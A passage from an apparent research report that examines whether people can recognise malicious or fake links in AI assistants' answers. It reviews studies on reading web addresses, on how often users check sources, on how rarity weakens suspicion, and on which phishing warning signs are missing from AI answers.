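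Asking users to confirm a link's domain would help with some of the bad links that AI assistants have given. Perplexity linked to a fake Wells Fargo page on Google Sites, and the prompt "Did you want to go to google[.]com?" would give the bank's customer a reason to stop. Such a prompt would help less with us-stussy[.]com, another bad link from Perplexity, because a shopper who doesn't know the clothing label's real address could easily say yes.

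Lain and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their tasks can show people that they have misread an address, but not which address is right. This may be a bigger problem in AI answers than in email. A phishing email often imitates a service that the recipient already uses, while people often ask an assistant for an address because they don't know it. A browser prompt could supply some of the missing information. Another commenter on Schneier's blog suggested that browsers tell users whether they have visited a site before or bookmarked it. That would help a bank's regular customers, but not someone buying from a shop for the first time.

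### Two meanings of "rely"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "rely". It can mean expecting users to catch some of the bad links that get past other defences, or treating users' vigilance as a reason to leave those defences out. The NCSC accepts the first and rejects the second, calling training worthwhile but making protection the employer's job. In an earlier version of its guidance, reprinted by EMCRC, a regional cyber security centre in England, it told organisations, "Your users cannot compensate for cyber security weaknesses elsewhere."

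Suppose an assistant's search system finds 1,000 malicious links, its filters remove 990, and users recognise half of the other ten. Five links succeed, instead of the ten that would have succeeded without the users' help. If the company then removes the filters because users are supposed to check, and users still recognise half, 500 links succeed. Recognising half the links is useful as a backup to the filters, but it isn't enough to replace them.

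A warning to double-check doesn't show which kind of reliance a company has in mind. OpenAI gives such warnings but also removes fraudulent sites from its index, so it doesn't leave everything to users. But *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) reports that providers' terms of service make users responsible for what the model produces, and argues that the terms alone can't settle who is liable. If a model kept defaming a public figure, such terms would make the people who had asked it questions liable, which the paper calls absurd. It cites a case in which a company was held liable for what its website's chatbot wrote, and a German ruling on Google's autocomplete. It expects courts to ask what users could reasonably expect of the output. The paper's example is defamation, so how a court would treat a malicious link is less clear. But a user who asks "Where do I log in to my bank?"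 and is confidently given a single link has good reason to expect the right site.

### Where the views part

Even when people agree on what "rely" means, they can disagree about the facts.

- Can people read a web address? Telling them to check it assumes that they can. Only 8.3% of the participants in Albakry and colleagues' survey could reliably tell a familiar name in a subdomain from one in the registered domain. If most people can't, the interface has to pick out the domain for them.
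- Do people look at addresses when nobody reminds them? Someone who can read an address perfectly well gets no protection from it if they don't look.
- Does it matter that the link comes from an AI assistant? If people trust a recommendation more than an unexpected email, studies of email could make them seem more careful than they are with AI answers. People might also become less wary because the signs they look for in an email are missing.
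- Do expertise and training help? If they help a lot, teaching people might be worth the time. If experts make many of the same mistakes, better instructions are unlikely to be enough.
- Does software do better? If filters catch nearly everything without blocking many genuine sites, there is little reason to give users more work. If they miss new sites, somebody still has to notice the fakes, at least until the filters catch up.

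## Can people tell from an address where it leads?

Most people can tell whose site an ordinary web address leads to, but most get it wrong when somebody has disguised the address, even if the address is all they have to look at. The two main studies appeared in 2020. Newer tests also find that people make many mistakes, though their results differ on which disguises are hardest. Even a person who reads an address correctly learns only the registered domain, not whether the bank or shop in question owns it.

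### Naming the site behind an address

Reynolds and colleagues wrote a program to disguise the addresses of 15 well-known shopping, email, news, banking and social media sites in 13 ways. They recruited American adults on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the answers of 94 after discarding 26 people who seemed careless or automated. Each person saw up to 19 addresses, with no message or web page around them, and typed in whose site they thought each one led to.

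The participants were right about 575 of 618 real addresses (93%) and 442 of 1,105 disguised ones (40%). Their accuracy depended heavily on the disguise.

| Disguise | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | www[.]paypal[.]com | 93.0% |
| Misspelling | twittter[.]com | 69.8% |
| Similar letters from another alphabet | "paypal" with a Greek rho for each "p" | 52.7% |
| Familiar name in the path | connection22[.]co/facebook[.]com | 39.8% |
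| "Secure" added to the name | secure-gmail[.]com | 36.2% |
| Number in place of a name | 127[.]0[.]0[.]1 | 35.0% |
| Familiar name as subdomain | bofa[.]com[.]sign-in[.]info | 31.1% |
| Long string of subdomains | www[.]facebook[.]com, then dozens of random characters, then the real domain | 25.8% |

AI assistants gave malicious links for Stüssy (us-stussy[.]com) and Russell & Bromley (russellbromleyofficials[.]com). In this table, those links are most like secure-gmail[.]com, because in each case somebody registered a real name with a plausible word added. Only about a third of the answers about that kind of disguise were right.

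Reynolds and colleagues scored answers generously. For a genuine PayPal address they accepted "PayPal" as well as the domain, and for a fake one they accepted "not real paypal". But they didn't list "I don't know" as an accepted answer, and a person who can't tell whose site it is may well decide not to click. The 40% therefore doesn't measure the hit rate, which is the share of bad links that a person rejects.

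The answers showed three ways of reading an address. Of the 94 participants, 69 mainly looked for the name of an organisation, such as Facebook. Another 15 wrote out the host name or registered domain, and 10 described what the site was for, such as logging in. The people who wrote out the domain did best, with a median of 62.5% correct, against 55.5% for those who looked for an organisation and 36.8% for those who described a purpose.

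The advantage was clearest when a familiar domain appeared in the subdomain. People who looked for the domain had the right idea but still got only 47.6% of those addresses right, compared with 28.6% for people who looked for an organisation. Those who looked for the domain did worse than the others on addresses made of numbers, which contain no domain. The two smaller groups had only 15 and 10 people, so these differences are rough estimates.

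In a second exercise, participants highlighted the parts of an address that told them whose site it was. One was the address of the American bank Chase's real login page, which began with secure05b[.]chase[.]com. Seventeen people marked the wrong part, and eight of those looked only at "secure05b". Two of the eight took it as a sign of security and six found it suspicious. The researchers also made up an address that contained the names of seven famous companies. None of the 55 people who saw the full version marked the right part. Few real addresses are that confusing, but the exercise also showed that people concentrated on the beginning of an address, a habit that matters for simpler ones too.

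### Choosing between two names

Albakry and colleagues tested a much larger group on one skill, telling which website an address would open. In April 2017 they showed 23 addresses to 1,929 people from Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a similar service used by researchers. Participants chose each answer from a list. The survey didn't mention security, and the researchers avoided the usual criminal tricks, because they wanted to see how people read addresses when nothing looks wrong.

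Twelve of the addresses combined an organisation's name with the word "profile" or "mobile". In six, the organisation's name was in the registered domain, as in profile[.]facebook[.]com, and in the other six it was in the subdomain, as in paypal[.]profile[.]com. On average, participants got 5.2 of the first six right and 1.2 of the second six. Someone who always picked the organisation, wherever its name appeared, would score 6 out of 12, and participants averaged 6.4.

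About 32% of people (623) always picked the organisation. (The paper's introduction gives 32.9%, which doesn't match this count.) Only 161 people, or 8.3%, got all twelve right. A single mistake was enough to rule someone out, but most of the others were far from a perfect score. Without those 161 people, the average number of correct answers on the six subdomain addresses falls below one.

Participants could also answer that the address would redirect them or that the right site wasn't on the list. Both answers are technically wrong but safer than expecting PayPal. When Albakry and colleagues counted them as correct, the average rose only from 6.4 to 7.

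A few addresses contained two famous names. For twitter[.]com/facebook[.]com, 62% correctly chose Twitter and only 6% chose Facebook. Reynolds and colleagues found that 39.8% were correct when a familiar name was in the path, but the real owner in their example was the unknown connection22[.]co. Picking the first famous name gives the right answer for Twitter but not for connection22, which may explain the difference. People did badly when the first famous name was the wrong answer. Only 15% chose Google for facebook[.]com@google[.]com, which leads to Google because a browser treats whatever comes before the @ sign as a user name.

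Albakry and colleagues don't consider the shortcut irrational. Most addresses people see contain one well-known name, usually that of the site's owner. Large companies also buy up or shut down many similar domains, so their customers see few exceptions. The shortcut fails when someone exploits it. Participants also rated an address as safer when they thought it led to the named organisation.

Albakry and colleagues tested whether people know a rule of URL syntax, with no hint of fraud, while Reynolds and colleagues tested whether people could say whose site it was or notice that something was off. This difference may explain why people answered correctly on the subdomain trick 31% of the time in the Reynolds study but only about 21% of the time in the Albakry survey. A person can sense that bofa[.]com[.]sign-in[.]info is fake without knowing who owns it, but paypal[.]profile[.]com looks harmless.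 Neither study required participants to decide whether to enter a password.

### What newer tests add

Both studies are older than ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Several newer studies also tested how people judge addresses, but in emails and text messages rather than AI answers.

*Influence of URL Formatting on Users' Phishing URL Detection* (Mossano, Kulyk and colleagues, 2023) tested 200 Germans on twelve emails from well-known companies, six of them with a phishing link. Participants had to hold the mouse over each link for at least a second, so that its address appeared, and then say whether it led to the company or to a phishing page. Those who saw the plain address identified 71% of the phishing links and wrongly rejected 12% of the good ones. Groups who saw the address in other formats did about equally well.

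The order of difficulty was almost the reverse of what Reynolds and colleagues had found. In the group with plain addresses, 85% rejected an address that began with www[.]google[.]com but belonged to megahoust[.]ru. Only 46% rejected dlh[.]com in an email from the delivery company DHL, and 42% rejected netfllx[.]com in one from Netflix.

The question participants were asked probably explains much of this. Mossano and colleagues asked directly about phishing, and half the emails were fake. A strange ending like megahoust[.]ru looks suspicious even to someone who has never heard of registered domains, whereas a good misspelling looks normal. The scoring in the older study may also have overstated how well people spot misspellings. Participants who wrote out the domain got 91% of those right, perhaps because copying "twittter" letter by letter counted as correct even if they hadn't noticed the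 mistake.

A British test had worse results. For *Design and Evaluation of an Anti-phishing Artifact Based on Useful Transparency* (2025), Beckmann, Berens and colleagues showed emails to a comparison group of 53 people, with each link's full address already visible at the bottom of the screen. The group rejected 50% of the phishing emails and 29% of the genuine ones. The paper appeared in 2025, but the researchers based participants' pay on the minimum wage of April 2020, the latest at the time, so the test is probably about as old as the first two studies.

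Results varied widely even within a single type of disguise. A fake Google address and a fake Facebook address both had the company's domain in the subdomain, but only 17% of the group rejected the Google one, while 77% rejected the Facebook one. The Google address was longer and ended in ordinary-looking code, which may have hidden the real domain, nimsky57[.]ru. Given this variation, a ranking of disguises based on one or two addresses each can't be very reliable.

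Lain and colleagues tested reading more directly by asking people to pick out the domain. Participants highlighted the domain of a genuine address correctly 55% of the time and incorrectly 30% of the time. (In the remaining cases they mostly reported the email or went back to it.) Their most common mistake was to mark the whole address or too much of it, even though a button beside the task explained what a domain is. In nearly half of the mistakes on phishing addresses, people named the imitated company's domain, such as paypal[.]com for an address that belonged to com-login[.]com. Albakry and colleagues had found the same error years earlier with different people.

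Familiarity with the Latin alphabet may also matter. When participants in Lain and colleagues' experiment had to retype the domain, 41% of those in Japan still followed misspelled links, compared with 17% in the United States and 8% in Germany. The Japanese participants were also older, and the researchers suspect that some misunderstood the tasks, so the alphabet may not fully explain the difference.

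Two smaller sources show what people rely on when they do look at an address. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), most participants who saw a phishing site's address saw it only in the browser, after they had clicked, and many were still fooled. One fake domain, docs-google[.]online, resembled the real docs[.]google[.]com. In interviews for *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), some people said they trusted a link because it contained their university's name, ended in "edu" or "net", or included their own name. An "edu" ending is some evidence, since only accredited American institutions can register such a domain, but anyone can register a "net" domain or put a recipient's name in a link.

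None of these experiments put the addresses in an AI answer, so applying their results to AI links requires an inference. That inference is fairly safe for the skill of reading an address. Reynolds and colleagues and Albakry and colleagues showed addresses on their own, and a person who misreads paypal[.]profile[.]com in a survey has no reason to read it better under a chatbot's answer. The hit rates from the email tests are less applicable because they depend on how suspicious people are, and a test in which half the messages are fake probably makes people more suspicious than an assistant's answer would.

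### Confidence

Before the exercises, 91 of the 94 participants told Reynolds and colleagues it was mostly or very true that they knew how to read a URL. Yet participants misread most of the disguised addresses.

The participants' confidence is more reasonable than it sounds. The question was about URLs in general, and they were right about genuine ones 93% of the time. Everyday experience reinforces it, because most links lead where they seem to. People who misread an address may never find out, especially if nothing bad happens. Only 17% of the participants said a fake website had ever harmed them.

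Some participants confidently relied on rules that don't work. When asked how they decide whether a link is safe, 29% mentioned "https", which criminals' sites have too. One participant wrote, "I know it is safe when it reads https." Another looked for Amazon's address and explained that "this should be the beginning of the link", but any fake with amazon[.]com in the subdomain would pass that test. About a quarter relied on whether the address looked familiar. One of them called it "quite frankly easy to tell" and then got every address right, as did three other people in the study. So confidence was no guide to who could do it. Participants' scores on a questionnaire about good security habits were only weakly related to their accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically reliable.

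Participants were less confident on mobile devices, where 86 of the 94 did most of their browsing. Eighty-seven said they knew how to see where a link leads before clicking it on a computer, but only 60 said they knew how to do so before touching a link on a phone or tablet.

### Who owns the domain?

A reader who knows all the rules can find the registered domain in bank-america[.]com and see that nothing is misspelled, but she still won't know whether the site belongs to Bank of America. A post on CircleID, a website about how the internet is run, uses this example to explain why authenticating email won't end phishing. Authentication, like the padlock, confirms the domain but not the company behind it. According to the post, the bank uses more than a thousand domains. The post links to a game in which players guess whether a given domain is one of them.

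Albakry and colleagues make the same distinction. They point out that even a computer can't easily determine whether microsoftemail[.]com belongs to Microsoft. Domains such as windows[.]net are harder still, because Microsoft rents out space there, which creates the same problem as Google Sites. They would rather researchers work on showing people who controls a page than on teaching them to read addresses.

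In an experiment by Lain and colleagues, American participants without help followed 79% of links with a misspelled domain and 77% of links whose domain added another word after the real name, as in example-login[.]com. Having to retype the domain cut the rate to 17% for misspelled domains, but only to 43% for domains with an added word. Retyping exposes a misreading, such as reading "googie" as "google". But a person can retype example-login[.]com correctly and still believe that the site belongs to Example. Participants followed these links even though they had a list of the addresses of services their fictional company used.

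Adding a hyphen can have a similar effect. In the experiment, 65% of the people who got no help followed a phishing link that used "fed-ex" for the delivery company FedEx. Showing the address again in larger type and asking for confirmation reduced this only to 60%, but cut the figure for "mircosoft" from 88% to 50%. Lain and colleagues explain that "mircosoft" is visibly misspelled, while "fed-ex" looks wrong only to someone who knows that the real domain has no hyphen. Beckmann and colleagues concede that displaying the domain by itself won't help much if the user doesn't know the right one, as with shop-total[.]com in place of shopping-total[.]com.

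The table below applies this to the kinds of bad link that AI assistants give. The entries follow from how each kind of link works and are not test results.

| Bad link | Does correct reading reveal it? | Does knowing the right address reveal it? | Does opening the page reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead page on a real site | No, the domain is genuine | Rarely, since few people know the addresses of single pages | Yes, an error appears |
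| Wrong organisation | Sometimes, if the domain contains another company's name | Yes | Usually |
| Phantom domain, still empty | No | Yes | Yes, no site appears |
| Phantom domain in criminal hands | No | Yes | No |
| Look-alike domain | Only if the name is misspelled and the reader notices | Yes, if the reader compares carefully | No |
| Fake page on a respectable host | Partly, since it reveals the host but not the page's author | Yes | No |
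| Clone of a closed retailer | No | Hardly, since the shop no longer has a right address | No |

Knowing how to read a URL helps least against phantom domains, which look like something the company would own and don't rely on a misspelling or misplaced name. The skill tested most thoroughly in the two studies from 2020 was telling a subdomain from a registered domain. That skill helps against older tricks, but the fake sites that assistants gave for Stüssy and Russell & Bromley didn't depend on people confusing the two.

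Knowing the right address helps with most of the malicious links in the table, and people often know their own bank's address. They may have typed it for years or seen it on letters and cards. A customer who remembers wellsfargo[.]com can reject a fake page on Google Sites without understanding subdomains. This is an important point in favour of relying on users, because a fake bank page can cost a victim far more than a fake shoe shop.

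But people who remember the name still have to compare it carefully with the address. The German participants surely knew how to spell Netflix, yet more than half of those who saw the plain address accepted netfllx[.]com. A bank can also have many addresses, so an address can be real even if it differs from the one a person knows. The six people who distrusted "secure05b" were wrong, because it was part of Chase's real address.

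A bank's customer can avoid both problems by using only the address she already knows, even when another might be genuine. She loses little by doing this, since the known address will get her to her account. A first-time shopper has no such address and must judge an unfamiliar domain. Even if he reads it perfectly, he can't tell from it who owns it.

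## Do people check links when nobody tells them to?

Knowing how to read a web address protects people only if they look at it, and they usually barely do. Even when researchers asked participants to find fake websites, the participants spent most of their time on the page and a few seconds on the address. Few people open the links that AI answers give as sources, and those who do check an answer usually run their own search. Studies of AI answers have recorded whether people check facts and open links, but how often people examine the address first has to be inferred from older research on browsers and email.

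### What people look at in a browser

Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson (2015), in *Why phishing still works*, showed 24 websites to 21 people, mostly from Carleton University in Ottawa, and tracked their eye movements. Fourteen of the sites were phishing attempts, including fakes of banks, PayPal and the university. The researchers explained what phishing was, then asked participants whether each site was legitimate and why they thought so.

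The participants took 87 seconds per site on average. They recognised 53% of the phishing sites and 79% of the genuine ones. One genuine site, a university survey page, lowered the second figure because it set off a browser security warning and eighteen people understandably rejected it. On the other nine genuine sites, people were right 86% of the time. Participants' confidence averaged 4.25 out of 5 and was about the same whether they were right or wrong.

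Participants spent 85% of their looking time on the page itself. They spent 6% on the padlock, "https" and address bar combined, and 9% on the rest of the browser's frame, such as the back button. By the paper's figures, the address bar alone accounted for just under 5%, or two to three seconds per site.

Everyone looked at the address bar at some point, but few learned much from it. Two of the fake sites used cartelon[.]ca instead of the university's carleton[.]ca, and only three people noticed. Eight people rejected one of these sites and ten rejected the other, often for mistaken reasons. Some thought the content was out of date, although it was identical to the real page. Only eight people rejected a PayPal page whose address was a string of numbers.

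Exploring a fake site could mislead participants further. Many of the fakes linked to the genuine site, as a criminal's copy might. Many participants followed one of these links, reached a working page without noticing that the address had changed, and decided that the fake was real.

People who looked more at the browser's frame tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.40 for the padlock, "https" and address bar combined. Neither figure is for the address bar alone, and the score counts genuine sites as well as fakes. One person who gave the security areas 1% of their time got 18 sites right, while another who gave them 15% got 16. The study had 21 participants and can't show that looking causes better judgment, since people who understand addresses also have more reason to look at them.

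The most worrying result was that 52% of the participants failed to recognise a fake of their own bank's site, even though customers often know their bank's address. Some judged familiar sites quickly because the sites looked the same as on their last visit.

The three people who did best searched Google for each site and compared what they found with the page in front of them. Their reported average of 22.3 out of 24 can't be right, since nobody scored above 22. Their method requires no skill at reading addresses, but it takes time, and two of the three started using it only after a few sites.

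Alsharnouby and colleagues call their results an upper bound because they told participants to look for fakes, whereas people normally have something else to do. That seems right about attention, but the browser and Windows XP computer they used are long out of date.

### In the middle of other work

Studies of email come closer to ordinary conditions. In the laboratory study *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, 115 students and staff worked through emails that included four phishing messages. All but one person fell for at least one, and 23 fell for all four. Success rates ranged from 30% for a message asking for credit card details to 88% for one that seemed to come from someone the recipient knew.

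In both laboratory studies, people were best at spotting fakes that requested card details. In Ottawa, 20 of the 21 participants rejected a page that offered to check whether their credit card had been compromised, the highest rate for any fake. People seem to respond more to what a page or message requests than to its address. A fake bank page linked in an AI answer requests only a user name and password, as the real page would.

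*Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates from a workplace. When more than 50,000 Walmart employees were sent simulated phishing emails, only 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email. At least three quarters did neither. Some of them may have spotted the trick, but others may have ignored the email or never opened it, so the click rate can't show how many people checked. Ignoring an unwanted email is also easy, whereas someone who has just asked an assistant for a link is waiting for it.

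The evidence is mixed on whether being busy makes people more careless. Binghamton University reports research in which people sometimes became much worse at detecting phishing when they were multitasking. Sarno and Neider (2021) found in *So Many Phish, So Little Time* that a heavy email load lowered accuracy when half the messages were fake. But in *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, the busier group did no worse, and people with less to do also missed fakes: 15 of the 57 fell for all four messages, compared with 8 of the 58 in the busier group.

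### Checking an AI answer

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates use nine AI assistants to answer questions such as why leaves change color in the fall. They asked the students to judge how accurate each answer was but gave them no instructions about the sources. ChatGPT had the highest rates of students hovering over sources (about 22%) and clicking them (about 12%). The students were still satisfied, mostly rating the assistants above 4 out of 5.

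Hovering over a link shows its address, so the hovering rate is the closest measure here of how often people check addresses. It's a loose measure because people may hover to preview the page, and they can read a source's name without hovering. Twelve students are also far too few for ranking the assistants or estimating rates among the public.

A larger experiment used a browser extension to record which pages people opened. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recruited 199 people on Prolific to answer six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant diversity. Each question appeared beside an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, with working links to the chatbot's sources. Three of the six answers each person saw were wrong. People could click a button to open a Google search, or use any other source.

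Most of the 199 people opened pages outside AI tools either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). On each question, 36% to 38% opened nothing else, not even another chatbot.

Participants checked the chatbot's wrong answers no more often than its correct ones, according to the log. More than half (115) said they checked under certain conditions, and most people said they went by intuition, such as an answer sounding wrong. The log suggests that this intuition didn't make them suspicious at the right moments.

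Trust in chatbots predicted checking more strongly than any other measured trait. In Yazan and colleagues' statistical model, someone one standard deviation more trusting than an otherwise similar person had about one-fifteenth the odds of opening an outside page. People were more likely to look elsewhere if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. Knowing terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" didn't predict checking, although people who knew them did better when the chatbot was wrong. A warm, chatty chatbot style didn't change how much people checked, but it made them more likely to agree with wrong answers.

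The researchers say people had this trust before the task, but they measured it afterward, when each person had seen three wrong answers. People who checked were more likely to notice the mistakes, so low trust could have led them to check, or checking could have lowered their trust. The sample may also be unusually diligent or unusually relaxed, because most people who started the survey quit when asked to install the extension. The search button beside every question was also a hint to check.

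Hardly anyone used the links the chatbot supplied. Those links accounted for about 1% of visits to pages outside AI tools, or roughly 20 visits across nearly 1,200 answers, based on the paper's averages. People who wanted to check the chatbot went to Google, which is a good way to test a claim and also kept them away from the pages the chatbot had linked to.

People also rarely click sources during ordinary browsing. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research study of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. People clicked a source inside the summary on only 1% of visits, and they clicked the ordinary results about half as often as when there was no summary. Searches that bring up a summary may need fewer clicks anyway, so Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen randomly assigned 1,000 people to use Google with or without the summaries. The summaries reduced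 clicks by 40%, according to MediaCat's *Study*.

### What people say they do

People say they are more careful than this. In a six-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of respondents said they consistently clicked through from AI search answers to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. The survey asked about habits, whereas Pew's 1% is a share of visits, and respondents may have been thinking of searches that mattered to them. Even so, the two figures are hard to reconcile, and some of the difference probably comes from people overstating how often they click.

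ChatGPT users in Britain report checking links less. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a nationally representative study by the polling company Ipsos for UK publishers. Only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's more conversational search. Around a quarter of monthly AI Mode users said they went no further than its answer, compared with almost 40% of daily users. These figures are also self-reported, and the publishers who paid for the study lose money when people don't click.

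In April 2026, the security company F-Secure surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom didn't use chatbots. Among those who did, 29.9% said they regularly checked answers, 34.6% said they did so only sometimes, and 35.5% said rarely or never (F-Secure, *AI chatbots*, 2026). Yet 89.5% said that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility. Users have largely accepted the responsibility that official advice gives them, but most admit that they don't check consistently.

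When asked why they didn't question an answer, 47.3% of respondents said they didn't look further if it sounded right, while 21.8% cited a lack of time or energy. The most common obstacle to checking was having no reliable source to check against (37.5%), a problem first-time shoppers also face.

F-Secure sells protection against online threats, and its questions were about answers in general, not links specifically. Its published figures don't support its claim that people check no harder when the subject is sensitive, such as money or health, because they don't break down checking by subject.

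### When the link is the answer

When people only want information, the low click rates mean they catch fewer errors, but also protect them from phishing, because a malicious page can't collect the password of someone who never visits it. A person who asks why leaves change color, reads the answer and closes the window may have learned something false, but hasn't been exposed to a malicious page.

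Someone who asks where to log in to a bank or buy a pair of shoes intends to click a link. Click rates from questions about leaves and plant diversity are therefore a poor guide to how often these people follow links, and probably greatly understate it. None of the experiments on AI answers asked participants to log in or pay.

People might well be more careful at such moments because they have money at stake. A customer who also searches for the bank has a decent chance of noticing that the assistant gave a different address. The three best participants in Ottawa checked in roughly this way.

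But a login link is also easier to accept unchecked than a fact is. Testing a claim about plant diversity means finding a second source, while most people would test a login link just by opening it, and a good fake appears to confirm the answer. If nearly half of chatbot users accept an answer because it sounds right, they may well accept a login page because it looks right. This is a guess about AI answers, based on the finding that people viewing websites spent 85% of their time looking at the page itself, even when told to be suspicious.

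### What rarity does to suspicion

Most links in AI answers are fine, which makes the bad ones harder to deal with in two ways, the first of which is arithmetic. Suppose someone judges 10,000 links, of which 0.28% are bad, the rate in Netcraft's 2026 test of login questions. Suppose they catch 40% of the bad links and wrongly flag 7% of the good ones. Those last two rates come from Reynolds and colleagues' results for naming the site behind an address, so the example only illustrates the effect of rarity.

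Of 10,000 links, 28 are bad. The person catches about 11 of them and misses 17. The person also wrongly rejects 7% of the 9,972 good links, or about 698. Of the 709 links rejected in total, about 11 are actually bad, or roughly one in 63.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of rejections that are right is

*b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

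When *b* is tiny, the good links swamp everything else. The same person with the same skill would look quite different if bad links were more common:

| Bad links | Caught | Missed | Good links rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (0.28%) | 11 | 17 | 698 | 1.6% |
| 500 (5%) | 200 | 300 | 665 | 23% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 2,000 | 3,000 | 350 | 85% |

Many laboratory tests use about as many fakes as genuine items, as in the last row, so participants have good reason to trust a suspicion, unlike someone using an assistant to find login pages. Shopping is closer to the middle row, since assistants in Podqi's test recommended a risky site in roughly 5% of answers, though that is a share of answers, not links.

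Catching more bad links would improve the accuracy of the person's rejections less than wrongly rejecting fewer good ones. If the person caught all 28 bad links but still rejected 7% of the good ones, only one rejection in 26 would be right. If they still caught 40% of the bad links but rejected only 0.7% of the good ones, one rejection in seven would be right.

A false alarm on a single link does little harm if the user can reach the bank another way. But after hundreds of false alarms, people learn to stop acting on their suspicions, which is reasonable if 62 out of 63 are wrong. They also get little practice at spotting bad links.

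The second effect is psychological. People get worse at spotting things that seldom appear. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested this in *Hacking The Human*, using simulated office work that involved sensitive personal information. Each participant dealt with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) gives more details of the design. The participants were 30 undergraduates with brief training in recognising phishing. They knew that the study was about phishing, but not how many attacks to expect. They could download attachments, reply with attachments of their own, or report an email as suspicious.

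Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed. As attacks became rarer, accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve, slowly at first and then steeply toward zero. The 1% rate matters most, but the experiment tested it with few attacks. Each student in that group saw only three among 300 emails, so if the students were divided evenly among the three rates, the whole group faced about 30 attacks.

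Sarno and Neider also found, in one of their three experiments, that people were less able to tell phishing emails from genuine ones when fewer of the emails were phishing. Detection was near chance in all three experiments, but participants were overconfident and didn't find the task especially difficult.

People could instead react to rarity by becoming less willing to reject links. They would then miss more bad links but raise fewer false alarms. In the example with 10,000 links, suppose the hit rate dropped to 20% and the false alarm rate to 1%. The person would reject only about 105 links, and one in 19 of those rejections would be right, up from one in 63. But they would catch about 6 bad links instead of 11. Sarno and Neider's result is more discouraging, because people who become worse at telling good links from bad miss more bad links without raising fewer false alarms.

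All of these experiments used email, so their results may not apply to AI answers. The rarest attacks that Sawyer and Hancock tested were also more than three times as common as the malicious links in Netcraft's AI answers. If accuracy keeps falling as attacks get rarer, users of assistants would do worse than the students in the 1% group, but nobody has tested this with AI links at such low rates.

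As filters remove more attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that are left, an effect Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". Filters can still make people safer overall. In their setup, a filter that reduced attacks from 20% of the emails to 1% would leave three attacks instead of 60. Someone who missed all three would be as safe as someone with no filter who caught 57 of the 60. But expecting users to catch, say, half of what the filter misses is probably too optimistic, because a better filter gives them less practice at spotting attacks.

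## Which warning signs an AI answer removes or replaces

A link in an AI answer lacks most of the signs that make people suspicious of a phishing email. The user asked for the link, the assistant that supplies it is genuine, and the surrounding text is calm and correctly spelled. A search results page also lacks several of these signs, but it usually shows where each result leads and lists rival sites together, which an AI answer may not do. Instead, the user gets citations, well-known names and the assistant's recommendation, which can make an answer more convincing without showing whether a link is safe. How much this matters is uncertain, because nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows people the same malicious link in an AI answer, an email and a list of search results.

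### Signs people use elsewhere

The entries in this table follow from how emails, search pages and AI answers work. They are not test results.

| Warning sign | Email | Search page | AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected arrival | Often | No, the user searched | No, the user asked |
| Odd sender | Often, if the reader looks | No sender | No, the answer comes from the assistant |
| Pressure to act quickly | Common in scams | Sometimes, in a site's own wording | Rarely, but the linked page may add it |
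| Bad spelling | Sometimes | Sometimes, in a site's own wording | Rarely, since the assistant writes the text |
| Visible address | Often behind a label, but hovering shows it | Usually at least the site's name or domain | Depends on the product and device |
| Competing results | No | Yes | Partly, if the answer has several links |

The most useful warning sign in email may be that a message is unexpected, because noticing this takes no technical knowledge. Someone who gets a message about a parcel she never ordered can be suspicious before she looks at any link, but someone who has just asked an AI for a bank's login page has no such reason for doubt. A very specific request may lower people's guard further. Futurism makes the plausible guess that a shopper who asks ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley bags may expect it to draw on the brand's official site.

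The sender's address can reveal a phishing email, for instance when a message from "the bank" comes from a private account. An AI answer offers no such clue because it always comes from the real assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Like the padlock in a browser, the assistant's identity doesn't show who runs the linked site.

Pressure to act quickly may return on the linked page. Tom's Guide, a consumer technology site, describes fake shops that display messages such as "Only 1 left!" and skip the step where a shopper confirms the order. Its writer has seen plenty of legitimate shops use the same pressure, so this sign is weak. It also appears only after the shopper follows the link. The writer also considers it a warning sign when a shop appears only in AI answers. That may be a better test, but a shopper has to search elsewhere to apply it.

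Bad spelling is becoming less useful as a warning sign in email as well, since criminals can have a language model write their messages. AI answers can hide it in a different way, by describing a badly written site in fluent prose. A search page usually shows a title and some text from the site, so a fake shop's clumsy wording may be visible before anyone clicks.

Another warning sign is a request for card details, which helped people in both of the laboratory studies described earlier. With an AI answer, this request appears only on the linked page, where the user has gone to pay and expects it.

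The links in an AI answer give users less to compare than search results do, because most of them are sources for different statements, whereas search results are alternatives to one another. If an assistant gives one link to a bank's login page and nine to articles about the bank, the user has nothing to compare the login link with. The number of links also varies between assistants. Ouyang and Narechania put 30 questions about subjects such as sports and science to nine assistants in July 2025. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 links per answer, Claude always gave 10, and DeepSeek averaged 2.1.

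### How assistants display links

The assistant and the device determine whether users can see an address before opening it. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, selecting a citation opens the source. On the desktop website, users can also point at a citation to preview it, but the page doesn't describe a preview for phones. A "Sources" button opens a list of cited pages and other relevant links.

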